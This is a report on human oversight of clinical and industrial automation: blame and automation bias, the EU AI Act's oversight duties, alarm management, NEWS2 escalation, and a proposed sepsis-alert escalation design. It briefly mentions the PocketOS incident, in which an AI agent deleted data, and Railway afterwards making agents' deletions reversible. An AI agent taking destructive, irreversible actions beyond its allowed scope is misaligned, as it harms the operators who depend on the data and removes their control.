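Interviews record people's beliefs about responsibility but can't show how they act under pressure. Some of the Jordanian participants had never used clinical AI and imagined how they would react. Even experienced users can misjudge their own behaviour. In the trauma experiment, several clinicians worried about contradicting the AI, yet participants rarely gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The Shanghai nurses said they checked AI output by hand, but observation or computer logs would be needed to establish how often they did so on a busy night.

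### How blame can distort a decision

Expected blame matters because the choice that minimizes it can differ from the one that minimizes expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor is 60% sure the AI's advice is wrong, and that following bad advice would harm the patient as much as rejecting good advice. The doctor should override the AI. But if the doctor expects three times as much blame for a bad outcome after overriding the AI as after following it, overriding has an expected blame of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following. A doctor who cared only about blame would follow the AI unless at least 75% sure it was wrong.

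Expecting blame might also lead clinicians to reject good advice from an AI. The Jordanian clinicians who would keep to conventional practice, for example, seem to expect more blame for following the AI than for ignoring it.

Blame also affects escalation. A junior doctor might call a senior about every case to share the responsibility, while a nurse might stay silent because colleagues treat an objection as defiance. The formula for when to escalate included only the recipient's time and effort. The harm to a nurse who speaks up can be much greater, and recalibrating the software does not reduce it.

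### Control-room operators

Control-room operators tend to accept automation of routine tasks but want to make decisions with wide consequences themselves. Swissgrid's Optimizer was neglected while it only gave advice, which is consistent with this preference. TenneT's survey measured trust but included no question about who would take the blame for a bad plan.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tested how operators respond to different ways of sharing authority with automation. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe two simulator studies in which participants acted as reactor operators in crews of three and followed emergency procedures. The studies used management by consent, in which the automation acts only if the operator approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects.

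Participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the arrangements, but their prior inclination to trust automation predicted how they used it. Management by exception sped up some responses, but in some scenarios it increased workload and time pressure, especially on simpler tasks. This may be because an operator has to stop an unwanted action before it happens.

The two arrangements also have opposite defaults when nobody responds. Under management by exception, silence counts as approval, so an investigator could later conclude that the operator had accepted an action the operator never noticed.

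### AI agents in nursing

Responsibility is harder to trace when an AI agent carries out several steps. For *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for studies published up to 10 September 2026 and included 28 reports. They counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal through more than one action, adapted to new information and, when circumstances required, used a tool, changed its surroundings or handed over a case. Thirteen reports described systems that met all three criteria, but only two of those reports evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients.

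One of the two was a randomised trial of an audio chatbot at an outpatient reception, with 2,164 patients in the analysis. When the system flagged a reply as uncertain, a nurse immediately reviewed or changed it. The system failed to flag 6 of 40 replies that researchers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. With so few such replies, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 29%. The trial did not measure how quickly nurses responded or what happened to patients afterwards.

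The other system made 1,606 telephone calls to prepare patients for medical procedures. A registered nurse had to review and sign off on every call, and nurses handled any concerns that needed escalation. In the second phase, 24 of 800 calls had a reliability problem, or about one in 33. Nurses reviewing those calls had to watch for rare problems, a kind of monitoring that Bainbridge warned people do badly.

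The two designs create different responsibility problems. At reception, the software chose which replies the nurse reviewed, so a nurse could not have corrected an error the software failed to flag. For the telephone calls, a nurse saw every transcript, and the signature makes that nurse an obvious person to blame for anything missed. El Arab and colleagues note that having a professional at the end of a process does not prove that the review was informed, timely or able to control the risk.

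The review found no study that tested how organisations assign responsibility after an AI error or put things right for the patient. It covered only peer-reviewed work in English related to nursing, so such studies may exist elsewhere. But hospitals adopting these agents have little evidence on whether a signature, a shared-liability rule or an independent investigation best prevents further errors.

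### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called one result of unclear responsibility a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France 447.

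The concept describes a risk to look for in an investigation, but blame does not always fall on the nearest person. The Kemeny Commission criticised training, procedures and the regulator as well as the operators at Three Mile Island. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder publicly blamed the AI agent and the hosting provider.

The opposing argument is that naming a responsible person keeps that person attentive, while sharing responsibility among developers, managers and staff may leave nobody feeling obliged to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found some support for this in a simulated flight task, where participants whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In an earlier simulator study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer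 errors. This is weaker evidence, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Accountability can help in this way only if checking would reveal the error. It could prompt a nurse to read a transcript more carefully before signing it. It would do little to help the participants in the Ohio State experiment if they could not recognise which predictions were wrong, and it would not help a nurse who never saw the chatbot's reply. The two positions are compatible. A hospital can name a responsible person, as long as that person has the information, authority and time to change the outcome.

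An investigator could test whether blame is fair by giving several competent colleagues the same information and time, without telling them how the case ended. If most of them made the same decision, blaming the individual would be unlikely to prevent a repeat.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

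The word "authority" only partly addresses the nurses' complaint. A hospital in Henderson's position might comply with Article 26 by making the charge nurse responsible for oversight, even if a bedside nurse still had no way to escalate an objection. Article 26 expressly leaves each organisation free to arrange its own staff and resources. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

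Article 26 sets out an escalation path for one problem, a system that may itself be dangerous. The deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend use. After a serious incident, the deployer must give notice immediately, starting with the provider. These duties concern the product and do not determine who decides about a patient, how soon, or who takes over the work once the hospital has switched the system off.

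The rules for police are much more specific. When police use biometric identification to search recorded material for a suspect, Article 26 generally requires them to request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data linked to that use. Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers were thus able to specify who must be asked, by when, and what happens after a refusal, but they did so for only this kind of decision.

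Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of both articles unchanged. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

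The European Union also narrowed the reach of these duties in several ways:

- **Older systems:** The duties cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could buy another copy of the same unchanged model later and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Safety components:** AI used solely for efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation, without a safety role, no longer counts as a safety component. It does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. The classification of a grid tool that plans cheaper switching could therefore depend on what happens when it is wrong.
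- **Medical devices:** The European Commission may limit Article 14 where medical device law gives equivalent protection. This power does not extend to Article 26.
- **Machinery:** AI in industrial machinery moves to separate rules. The Commission must carry over the design requirements, including those on oversight, by 2 August 2028, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26.

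Organisations must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 changes make clear that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The AI Act does not determine who compensates an injured patient. A separate EU directive on product liability makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive could shift some of the cost from hospitals and clinicians to manufacturers, but an injured patient would still have to prove that the software was defective. That may be difficult when an alert was reasonable given the available data but the treatment was wrong for the patient.

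### US rules on clinical software

US law approaches oversight through the definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from device regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software. In the 2022 version, it treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device and warned that automation bias may increase when people have too little time to consider other information. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation.

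The guidance helps developers determine which software the FDA regulates. It does not require a hospital to name the person who receives an alert, set a deadline for answering it or decide what happens if nobody responds. The annotations in the Ohio State experiment also suggest that the chance to review the reasons for a recommendation may protect patients less than lawmakers assumed.

### Industrial control systems and nuclear plants

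In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. They advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions, to build in failsafes for the AI, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to decide who takes over and how quickly.

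Older rules that do not mention AI can be more precise. US grid reliability standards, which became mandatory after the 2003 blackout, require a transmission operator to follow its regional coordinator's instructions unless this would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. An operator that cannot comply must tell the coordinator. When a line or other part of the grid exceeds a limit that protects against cascading failure, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring it back within the limit. These duties apply whether the warning comes from AI, conventional software or a telephone call.

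US nuclear licensing rules go further still, and have long required a licensed senior operator in the control room whenever a reactor is running. In an emergency, the crew may depart from the plant's licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public, but a senior operator must approve it first, and the plant must then notify the regulator within an hour. The rules reduce the risk of an unanswered call by keeping someone with the necessary authority in the room. Watkins and colleagues, however, state that their research letter is not regulatory guidance, so its findings on automation create no duties.

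| Rule or guidance | Recipient | Time limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None for most systems; the design must allow human oversight | None | A way to stop the system safely |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent people with authority, whom the organisation chooses | None for operating decisions | Suspend a system that may be dangerous |
| Article 26, police searches | A court or administrative authority | 48 hours | Stop and delete the data if refused |
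| FDA guidance | None | None | None |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | None specified | None | Fail-safe design, voluntary |
| US grid standards | The regional coordinator | 30 minutes for the most dangerous limits | Tell the coordinator if unable to comply |
| US nuclear licensing rules | A senior operator | Approval before acting | A senior operator always in the control room |

A general law on AI could reasonably leave out some of these details. A 30-minute limit might suit a patient with a high warning score on a ward, but would be far too long for an injured child who is losing blood. Article 26 covers hospitals, power companies and many other organisations, so no single time limit would work for all of them. Lawmakers could instead require each organisation to set its own recipient, deadline and fallback, and to record them before it switches the system on. An inspector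 could then compare those records with what staff did, using the system logs that Article 26 already requires organisations to keep for at least six months.

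## Designing alarms and escalation paths

An organisation has to choose recipients, deadlines and fallbacks for its alarms, even where the law doesn't specify them. Chemical plants have a well-developed method for this, and its first step is to decide whether an alarm should exist.

### An alarm needs a response

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion in July 1994. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites the case and sets out principles for alarm design. Every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for operators to complete it before conditions at the plant get worse.

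Three documents turn these principles into a working method: the standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation; its international counterpart, IEC 62682; and EEMUA 191, an industry guide from a British association of equipment users. The *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, advises plants to show only alarms that are linked to a response. A normal event such as a pump stopping should not appear as an alarm.

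An operator has to detect an alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, act, and check whether the action worked. Chemical Engineering's *Understand cure high alarm rates* estimates that operators can generally do this once every ten minutes, or about 150 times a day, without neglecting their other work. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives somewhat looser typical targets, shown in the table.

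| Measure, per operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms in a day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Most alarms in any 10-minute period | 10 or fewer | More than 10 |

A plant can meet most of these targets on a day with a severe burst of alarms. Suppose 140 alarms sound in one ten-minute period and none sound for the rest of the day. The daily total is well under 288, and only one of the day's 144 ten-minute periods (0.7%) has more than ten alarms, so only the last row shows the problem. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* calls such a burst an alarm flood, and counts it as over only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island faced an alarm flood, with more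 than 100 alarms within minutes.

### Reviewing 9,000 alarms at a chemical plant

The Solvay Novecare plant in Pasadena, Texas, opened in 2015 and soon had an alarm problem. Most alarms had the top priority, "critical", by default. Old alarms filled three or four pages of the operators' display, and the alarm horn had stayed off since commissioning because there were so many nuisance alarms. Equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing. Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, in *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, describe how the company, their employer, carried out a review:

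1. The team measured the alarm system's performance against the ISA-18.2 targets.
2. Staff from operations, engineering and maintenance wrote an "alarm philosophy", a document that fixes what counts as an alarm and how to set its priority.
3. They reviewed each alarm and recorded its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action and the time available. To qualify, an alarm had to signal something unexpected that an operator could act on.
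4. They loaded the results into the control system, so that an operator can look up the cause, action and time limit when an alarm sounds.

Under ISA guidance, a review should also decide each alarm's setpoint, the value at which it sounds. At Solvay, operators from every shift took part in the review, and senior operators could identify redundant alarms and which alarm would come first in a sequence. The team covered about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most five and a half hours. That allows an average of at most about 26 seconds per alarm, so they must have handled many in groups or outside the meetings.

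The number of alarms fell by 84%, with only 10 to 12 active at any one time, and the plant turned the horn back on. Its insurer gave it a rating that only 6% of the insurer's customers reach. These results are good evidence that the review removed needless alarms, but weaker evidence that it made the plant safer. Scofield and colleagues give no count of missed alarms or accidents before and after, and companies that sold the plant its control system and review software took part in the project.

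One of the changes resolved an ambiguous cue. Low pressure at a pump's outlet can mean that the pump has failed or that someone has turned it off, and the old alarm sounded in both cases. The team added a second signal to distinguish them, so the new alarm also checks whether the pump is running and stays silent if it is off.

### Removing low-value alerts in hospitals

Nurses have led similar reviews. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) describes a project in which nursing informatics specialists systematically identified interruptive alerts to retire or redesign, which reduced the burden on nurses. The paper gives no figures for the reduction, so it is hard to compare with the result at Solvay.

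*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages less than five seconds per alert, which is too short to investigate a patient's condition.

Xie and colleagues recommend separate owners and methods for software alerts and for bedside monitor alarms. Monitor alarms set off by loose electrodes require better care of the sensors, whereas software alerts set off by badly chosen rules require changes to the rules. They also warn that fewer alarms are not an improvement if staff learn of important signals later or have to watch patients more closely themselves.

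The industrial rule helps in judging a sepsis alert that is right only one time in five. The alert may well be worth keeping if the defined response is a two-minute bedside check, but if the response is two litres of fluid, the alert needs a further check before anyone gives the fluid.

### NEWS2: a responder for every score

NEWS2, the British early warning score, defines who responds to a patient and how often staff measure the patient's vital signs. The table summarises the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017).

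| Score | Vital signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1 to 4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single sign | At least hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5 or 6 | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and requests an urgent assessment |
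| 7 or more | Continuously | The nurse informs a senior doctor immediately, and a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The path also covers missing data. The Royal College of Physicians calls for an immediate response if staff have the right equipment but cannot get a reading. On Air France 447, by contrast, the software discarded implausible sensor values and the stall warning stopped.

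Hospitals follow the table only loosely. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined 765 respiratory admissions in Nottingham of patients for whom staff had recorded at least one task related to deterioration. Outside office hours, staff recorded 8,971 sets of vital signs with a score of 5 or more, but only 586 (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review.

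Not all of the other 93.5% were failures, because a patient who stays ill can score 5 many times in a night while a treatment plan is already in place. Experienced nurses called coordinators saw every score in the hospital and decided which ones to send to doctors. Overall, 57.6% of reviews led to a change in treatment, but only 38% did when the score was exactly 5. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff often requested those reviews because the protocol required it, without being especially worried.

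Staff also requested 101 of the 687 reviews for patients who scored below 5. One reason may be that the score misses some changes, because NEWS2 gives two points for any extra oxygen and a patient whose need rises from 1 litre a minute to 15 gets no further points. Staff did notice such changes. Patients whose oxygen had just been increased were 1.8 to 3.4 times as likely to get a review as patients on a similar, stable amount. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen, 2017) reports that Danish nurses described a similar gap in their system, where a rise in breathing rate from 25 to 44 breaths a minute leaves the score unchanged.

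At the Danish hospital, an earlier analysis of 144 serious events, such as cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths, had found that staff followed the whole protocol in only 12. As with accident reports, this does not show that the lapses caused the harm, because nobody counted lapses among patients who recovered. The 18 nurses in the focus groups gave two reasons for lapses. The protocol required them to inform a doctor at a score of 3, which they considered unrealistic because so many medical patients scored that high. Many nurses also avoided calling the emergency team because they found its attitude negative.

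There is some evidence that early warning scores save lives despite such lapses. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, combined eleven studies and found 21% lower odds of in-hospital death when staff used the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). That would reduce a death rate of 5% to about 4%. They rate the certainty as low because 17 of the 20 studies in the review only compared periods before and after the score's introduction, and other aspects of care may also have changed between those periods.

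### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Before the Three Mile Island accident, emergency procedures at US nuclear plants required operators to diagnose the cause of an emergency and then follow the steps for that cause, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong steps. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes the guidelines that the industry developed after the accident, which direct operators to check key measurements, act on them, and check again as conditions change or equipment comes back into service.

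A procedure could require operators to keep emergency cooling on until temperature and pressure show that the water in the reactor is safely below boiling point. Operators can follow this rule without knowing whether a valve is open or closed. At Three Mile Island, where a valve had stuck open, such a rule would have kept the cooling on while operators worked out what was wrong.

An early assessment, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, identified a weakness in this approach, which is that very different accidents can produce the same symptoms. A response to symptoms is safe only if it suits every accident that could produce them. The Point Lepreau nuclear plant in Canada therefore developed two tracks, according to *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues. Operators use one when they recognise the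 cause and have a procedure for it, and the other when critical safety measurements are outside their limits.

A hospital can use the same idea by looking for steps that are safe under every likely explanation. For a patient with low blood pressure, these include repeating the measurement, taking blood for tests and calling a doctor. They don't include giving a large infusion of fluid, which can harm a patient with heart failure.

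### Fixed rules and graded authority for AI

Training can teach a model to apply an escalation threshold, but not to estimate reliably how likely it is to be right. Designers can therefore add limits that do not depend on the model's confidence. *A Trusted AI-Driven Parent-Baby Companion App as a Perioperative Support Tool* (Lobe, 2026) proposes such limits for an app that would advise parents whose child is recovering from surgery. A language model would answer the parents' questions, but separate software with fixed rules would override it and trigger an immediate escalation if the child had a fever above 101°F (38.3°C), passed no urine, or had new or worsening drainage from the wound.

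Such a rule still works when the model is confidently wrong. It should be able to trigger a call but never cancel one, so a gap in the rules leaves the family no worse off than with the model alone. The rule also needs reliable input. In the tests with clinical messages, a program that searched for danger phrases missed every reworded version, so the app would do better to ask parents for a temperature than to search their messages for the word "fever". Lobe's design is still a proposal, and nobody has measured how many needless calls it would cause.

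Designers can also limit what a model may do on its own. *From data to decision* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes using wearable sensors to detect heart damage from cancer treatment. In this proposal, an alert never starts a treatment. A moderate risk leads to a blood test and questions about symptoms, and a high risk leads to a rapid heart scan or a specialist consultation. Zhou and Wang add that the escalation path should specify responsibilities and timing.

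Their design gives software authority over checks but not treatment. The table extends this by grading authority according to how easily staff can undo an action.

| Type of action | Example on a ward | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collects information | Repeating a blood pressure reading | The software |
| Easy to undo before it does harm | Moving a patient up the list for review | The software, which informs a named nurse |
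| Hard to undo | Giving a large infusion to a patient whose kidneys have failed | A doctor, beforehand |
| Hard to undo, but waiting is also dangerous | Treating shock when no doctor answers | Staff, under a standing order that doctors have approved in advance |

The right row depends on the patient as well as the action, so software that does not know whether a patient's kidneys work should treat a large infusion as hard to undo. Sometimes it is easier to make an action reversible than to change who is allowed to take it. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway made agents' deletions reversible for 48 hours.

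### Rewriting the sepsis alert

The following design applies these methods to a patient who, like the woman in Henderson, arrives by ambulance with low blood pressure and may be on dialysis. It is an untested illustration, not a clinical protocol, and a hospital's emergency, kidney and intensive care doctors would have to set the doses and times.

The original flag led straight to a large infusion. The new alert indicates only that the patient might have sepsis, not that the full dose of fluid is safe. It immediately triggers the steps that are safe either way, which are checking vital signs, running blood tests and preparing antibiotics for a doctor to approve. The full dose is given only after a separate check that it is safe.

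**Trigger.** The software searches the patient's record for dialysis, kidney failure and heart failure. An empty record never counts as "no", so if the software finds none of these, the nurse looks for a dialysis catheter or a fistula (a surgically joined artery and vein, usually in the arm) and asks the patient or the ambulance crew. The nurse then records "yes", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" counts as "yes", just as confusion counts as new in NEWS2 until someone confirms otherwise. After either answer, a fixed rule blocks the full dose until a doctor decides, even if the model predicts sepsis with high confidence. Any member of staff can also trigger the call by objecting to the treatment.

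The call goes to a named emergency physician on the shift, because a doctor can change the dose and, under the US reporting rules, document the reason. It bypasses the charge nurse, who may lack the authority to make an exception.

**Message.** The nurse phones, and the same text appears on the doctor's screen:

> The patient in bed 4 has possible but unconfirmed sepsis. Blood pressure is 82/44, and there is a dialysis catheter below the collarbone. The full fluid dose (2,100 ml) is on hold. A decision is needed by 14:10 on whether to give the full dose, small doses with checks, or a drug to raise blood pressure.

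The message begins with what is known and states what is uncertain. It leaves out the risk score, because in the Ohio State experiment a prominent prediction overwhelmed the other evidence. It also offers more than one option, as TenneT's grid tool does, so the doctor can do more than accept or reject a single recommendation.

The doctor has three minutes to answer and ten minutes from the first call to decide. NEWS2's 30 minutes would be too long for a patient who may be in shock.

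If the first doctor does not answer within three minutes, the call goes to a second doctor. If neither has answered after six minutes, it goes to the hospital's emergency team. If each doctor missed one call in ten for unrelated reasons, both would miss only one in a hundred. But a major road accident could occupy both at once, so the second doctor should come from another department, such as intensive care.

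If nobody has decided after ten minutes, the nurse gives 250 ml of fluid under a standing order, about an eighth of the full dose for a 70-kilogram patient. The nurse then checks the patient's breathing and oxygen level, stops the fluid if breathing gets worse, and keeps calling either way. The small dose starts treatment, and the patient's response gives the doctor useful information. As the unanswered-call example showed, the choice of default can matter more than the threshold.

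In this design, recording the catheter would have put the full dose on hold without Hart having to refuse an order. It would also have started the call, so a physician would have heard about the problem even if none was within earshot.

Under this design, a patient with sepsis whose dialysis status is unknown could wait up to ten minutes longer for fluid. Staff in a hurry might also record "no" without checking. The hospital could detect this by comparing the answers with dialysis records afterwards. It would also need to track delays in treatment as closely as harm from fluid.

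### Situations that nobody wrote down

Critics of written escalation paths can point out that procedures do not cover every emergency. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, filmed crews from two nuclear plants in simulators and analysed 38 cases. Although the crews had highly prescriptive procedures, in a number of instances they could handle the emergency only by working out for themselves what was happening and planning a response that the procedures did not fully cover.

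Written escalation paths also go out of date. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveyed the country's nuclear plants about their severe accident guidelines. According to Lochbaum, every plant had them, but only 75% had updated them to match changes to the plant, and only 60% had used them in exercises. At one reactor, the guidelines told operators to prevent a hydrogen explosion with equipment that the owner had stopped maintaining and planned to remove. A hospital's escalation path could similarly end with the phone number of a doctor who has left.

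An escalation path can help even in an unforeseen situation, because it only has to specify who decides, how soon, and what happens if nobody answers. It does not have to describe the situation, which is why the trigger in the sepsis design includes any objection from staff. The crews in the simulator study had both procedures and judgement, so the study supports combining the two, but it did not test how the crews would have managed without procedures.

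However, staff have to believe that they are allowed to use their judgement. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* found that some nurses felt they were breaking the protocol when they measured vital signs more often than it required. The protocol set only a minimum, and clinical concern was supposed to override it, but the nurses feared making mistakes. A hospital would have to show them that it welcomes such exceptions, for example by thanking staff for calls that turn out to be unnecessary. Even then, staff will not call about an unforeseen danger if it does not worry any of them.

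### Overloading the people who answer

More escalation also means more work for the staff who respond. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and in some cases staff deliberately switched the alarms off.

The Nottingham figures show how a sensible rule can become unworkable. The 8,971 high scores came from about six months of nights, evenings and weekends, or roughly 49 a day. A 15-minute medical review for each would have taken about 12 hours of a doctor's time every day, for one group of respiratory patients. At the same rate, the 687 reviews that took place would have taken less than an hour a day.

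A hospital can reduce staff workload and still keep its escalation path. It can remove low-value alerts before adding new ones, and doctors can set a higher threshold for a patient whose score is always raised. In *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units*, eight units set their own intervals for measuring some or all patients' vital signs. Fixed intervals can save staff time when a patient is stable, but measurements no longer become more frequent automatically when the score rises.

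The sepsis design limits the doctor's workload by requiring calls only about patients for whom the full dose may be unsafe. Suppose an emergency department gets 20 sepsis flags a day, one for a patient on dialysis and two for patients whose dialysis status is unknown. At ten minutes each, those three calls would take half an hour of a doctor's time. If staff recorded "unknown" for half of the patients, there would be at least ten calls a day, and the hospital would do better to improve its access to dialysis records than to add another doctor to the rota.

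Experienced nurses can also filter calls, as the Nottingham coordinators do, but this moves some of the burden to them and adds another point where a call can be held back. Among the Nottingham patients who never had an urgent out-of-hours review, 7.3% died in hospital. Some may have been beyond further treatment, and Gonem and colleagues could not tell whether an earlier call would have saved any of the others. A hospital that filters calls should therefore have a doctor regularly review a random sample of the calls that nurses did not pass on.
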